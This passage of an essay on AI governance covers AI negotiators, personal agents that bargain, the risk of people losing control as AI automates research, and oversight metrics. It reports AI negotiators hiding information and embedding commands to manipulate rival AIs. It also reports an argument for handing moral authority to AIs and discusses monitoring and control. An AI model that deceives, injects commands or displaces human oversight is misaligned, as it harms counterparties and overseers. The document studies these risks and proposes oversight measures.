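Later experiments let AI negotiate as well as draft. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm negotiators did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some negotiators hid information or put commands in their messages to manipulate the other side's AI. None of these experiments involved governments, but a government using an AI negotiator would have to plan for such tactics.

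### Personal agents that bargain

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes that personal AI agents bargain for their users, rather than have a central mediator decide what is best for everyone. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people can settle many conflicts by paying one another if bargaining takes little time, effort or money and everyone knows who holds which rights. Bargaining usually takes too much of all three, but AI agents could greatly reduce what it requires.

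Suppose a data centre in Estmark makes noise that does €300 of harm a year to each of 1,000 households in Norland, or €300,000 in total. Quieter fans would cost the company €200,000 a year, so they are worth buying. If the households have a right to quiet, the company will buy the fans. If the company has a right to make noise, the households could pay €200 each for the fans, but they won't if arranging the deal costs each of them more than €100 in time and lawyers' fees. If AI agents could arrange it for €1 a household, the deal would be worth making.

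The fans get installed either way, but in the second case the households pay for them, so the result depends on who held the right at the start. It also depends on wealth, because if the households could afford only €100 each, the noise would continue, even though they would never have sold a right to quiet for less than €300. Better agents could widen the gap further. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that different AI models got significantly different deals for their users in simulated consumer sales.

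Cheap bargaining does not stop people from cheating, either. A household could claim not to mind the noise and let its neighbours pay.

In Krier's scheme, governments still set the limits on what people may trade and enforce the bargains, but nobody does this between countries. A Coasean bargain also assumes that rights are already settled, and Norland and Estmark disagree about whether citizens have a right to see the six disputed items or the state has a right to hide them. Agents could still settle thousands of smaller cross-border disputes about noise, fees and delays. They would start to rule if people stopped reading the bargains their agents accepted, or if one company supplied most of the agents and could bias every bargain at once.

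### Would people stay in charge?

All these designs assume that people can keep final authority as AI becomes more capable. Mowshowitz doubts this, so the only alternative to handover he considers better is not building superintelligent AI. He does not defend handover as a good outcome, but he criticizes its opponents, in the phrase "The Plan is No Plan", for talking about doing "something democratic" without a mechanism that would produce it.

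Competition is one reason human control might fail. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, as saying that betting on the machine future has been the best predictor of success for decades. In roon's view, organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever they set out to do.

AI companies already feel this pressure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions of Anthropic's Claude spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Removing the wait would make a session up to five times as fast. The more of a process a company automates, the more each remaining human step holds it back. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face the same pressure in defence.

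The other reason is that people may no longer understand what they are approving. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told US senators that people at AI companies now resemble managers of AI employees, but would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on explanations written by AIs. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that leading companies intend this change and that people would eventually read results and reports. A board can control managers whose work it only partly understands because it can hire outside auditors, but in the company Kokotajlo describes, the auditors would probably be AIs too.

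Those who think people can stay in charge are counting on such auditors. The clearest example is Boaz Barak's plan to have AI monitor AI, but Mowshowitz notes that even Barak expects people to lose control quickly if things continue as they are. The plan also depends on capping the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to do that.

A treaty that slowed everyone could preserve human control if that control is unstable because rivals overtake anyone who goes slowly. But if the problem is that people cannot supervise something far more intelligent than they are, slowing down would only buy time, perhaps enough to find a better method. Mowshowitz has surveyed the plans he knows but has not shown that every possible plan would fail, and he would welcome a better one. His own alternative is also vulnerable to competition, since it would fail if a single government or company kept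 building.

Some of the people who would have to slow down want help doing so. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some AI builders want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. According to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Signing a letter is much easier than falling behind a competitor, but the letter suggests that many signatories see the race as a commitment problem that governments could solve.

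Human control will probably last longest where delay does little harm. Norland's minister can spend a week on an accident record without losing anything to Estmark, but cannot take that long to respond to a cyberattack. The two countries might therefore keep full authority over reconciling their laws while gradually losing it over defence.

An essay in Forethought's newsletter questions whether people should want to keep control. It argues that AIs which reflect carefully on philosophy would be more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly, and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe. It responds to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the present course may disenfranchise far more beings, because digital minds could be among them. Somebody would still have to identify which AIs reflected well, and on Estlund's view, answering moral questions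 correctly would not entitle those AIs to rule.

### What governments could measure

To act before people lose control, governments would need to know how much AI companies have already automated. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for misalignment, track three things that companies hand to AI: the work, the review of that work, and the decisions.

At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90 percent of the code. In August 2026 it led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The share in February was less than 1 percent. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers would need almost two years to read them at that rate, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.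 People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

These figures are public because the company chose to publish them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to write a common standard for reporting to the government. Most of their measures would also suit a ministry that took advice from a coordinating AI.

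| What to find out | Test in an AI company | Similar test in a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers catch problems? | Plant flaws and count those that both AI monitors and people miss | Plant errors in the AI's reports on conflicting laws |
| How quickly do people act? | Time the gap between an AI's action and a human correction | Time the gap between bad advice and its withdrawal |
| Which decisions stay with people? | List them, and report every case in which an AI made one | List the powers that only ministers may use |
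| Do people really decide? | Submit flawed proposals and count how many people reject | Send ministers flawed recommendations and count the rejections |

The last test comes closest to detecting when advice becomes rule. If Norland's ministers rejected 60 of 100 bad recommendations in the first year and only 10 in the fifth, they would have largely stopped deciding, even though the law still gave them the final say. The test would probably overstate how carefully ministers review recommendations, because people take more care when they suspect a test. American airports use a similar method, adding false images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays to see how often they spot them.

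Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under. Apollo has an interest in more testing, since it offers a monitoring product and evaluates models for AI companies. Embedded evaluations are useful but depend on the company's goodwill. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway.

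A government that wants to slow AI research, order an emergency shutdown or join a treaty on training needs to know how much of a company's work people still do, and whether anyone there could carry out an order. A duty to report could provide this information, though it would not stop the company from automating further.
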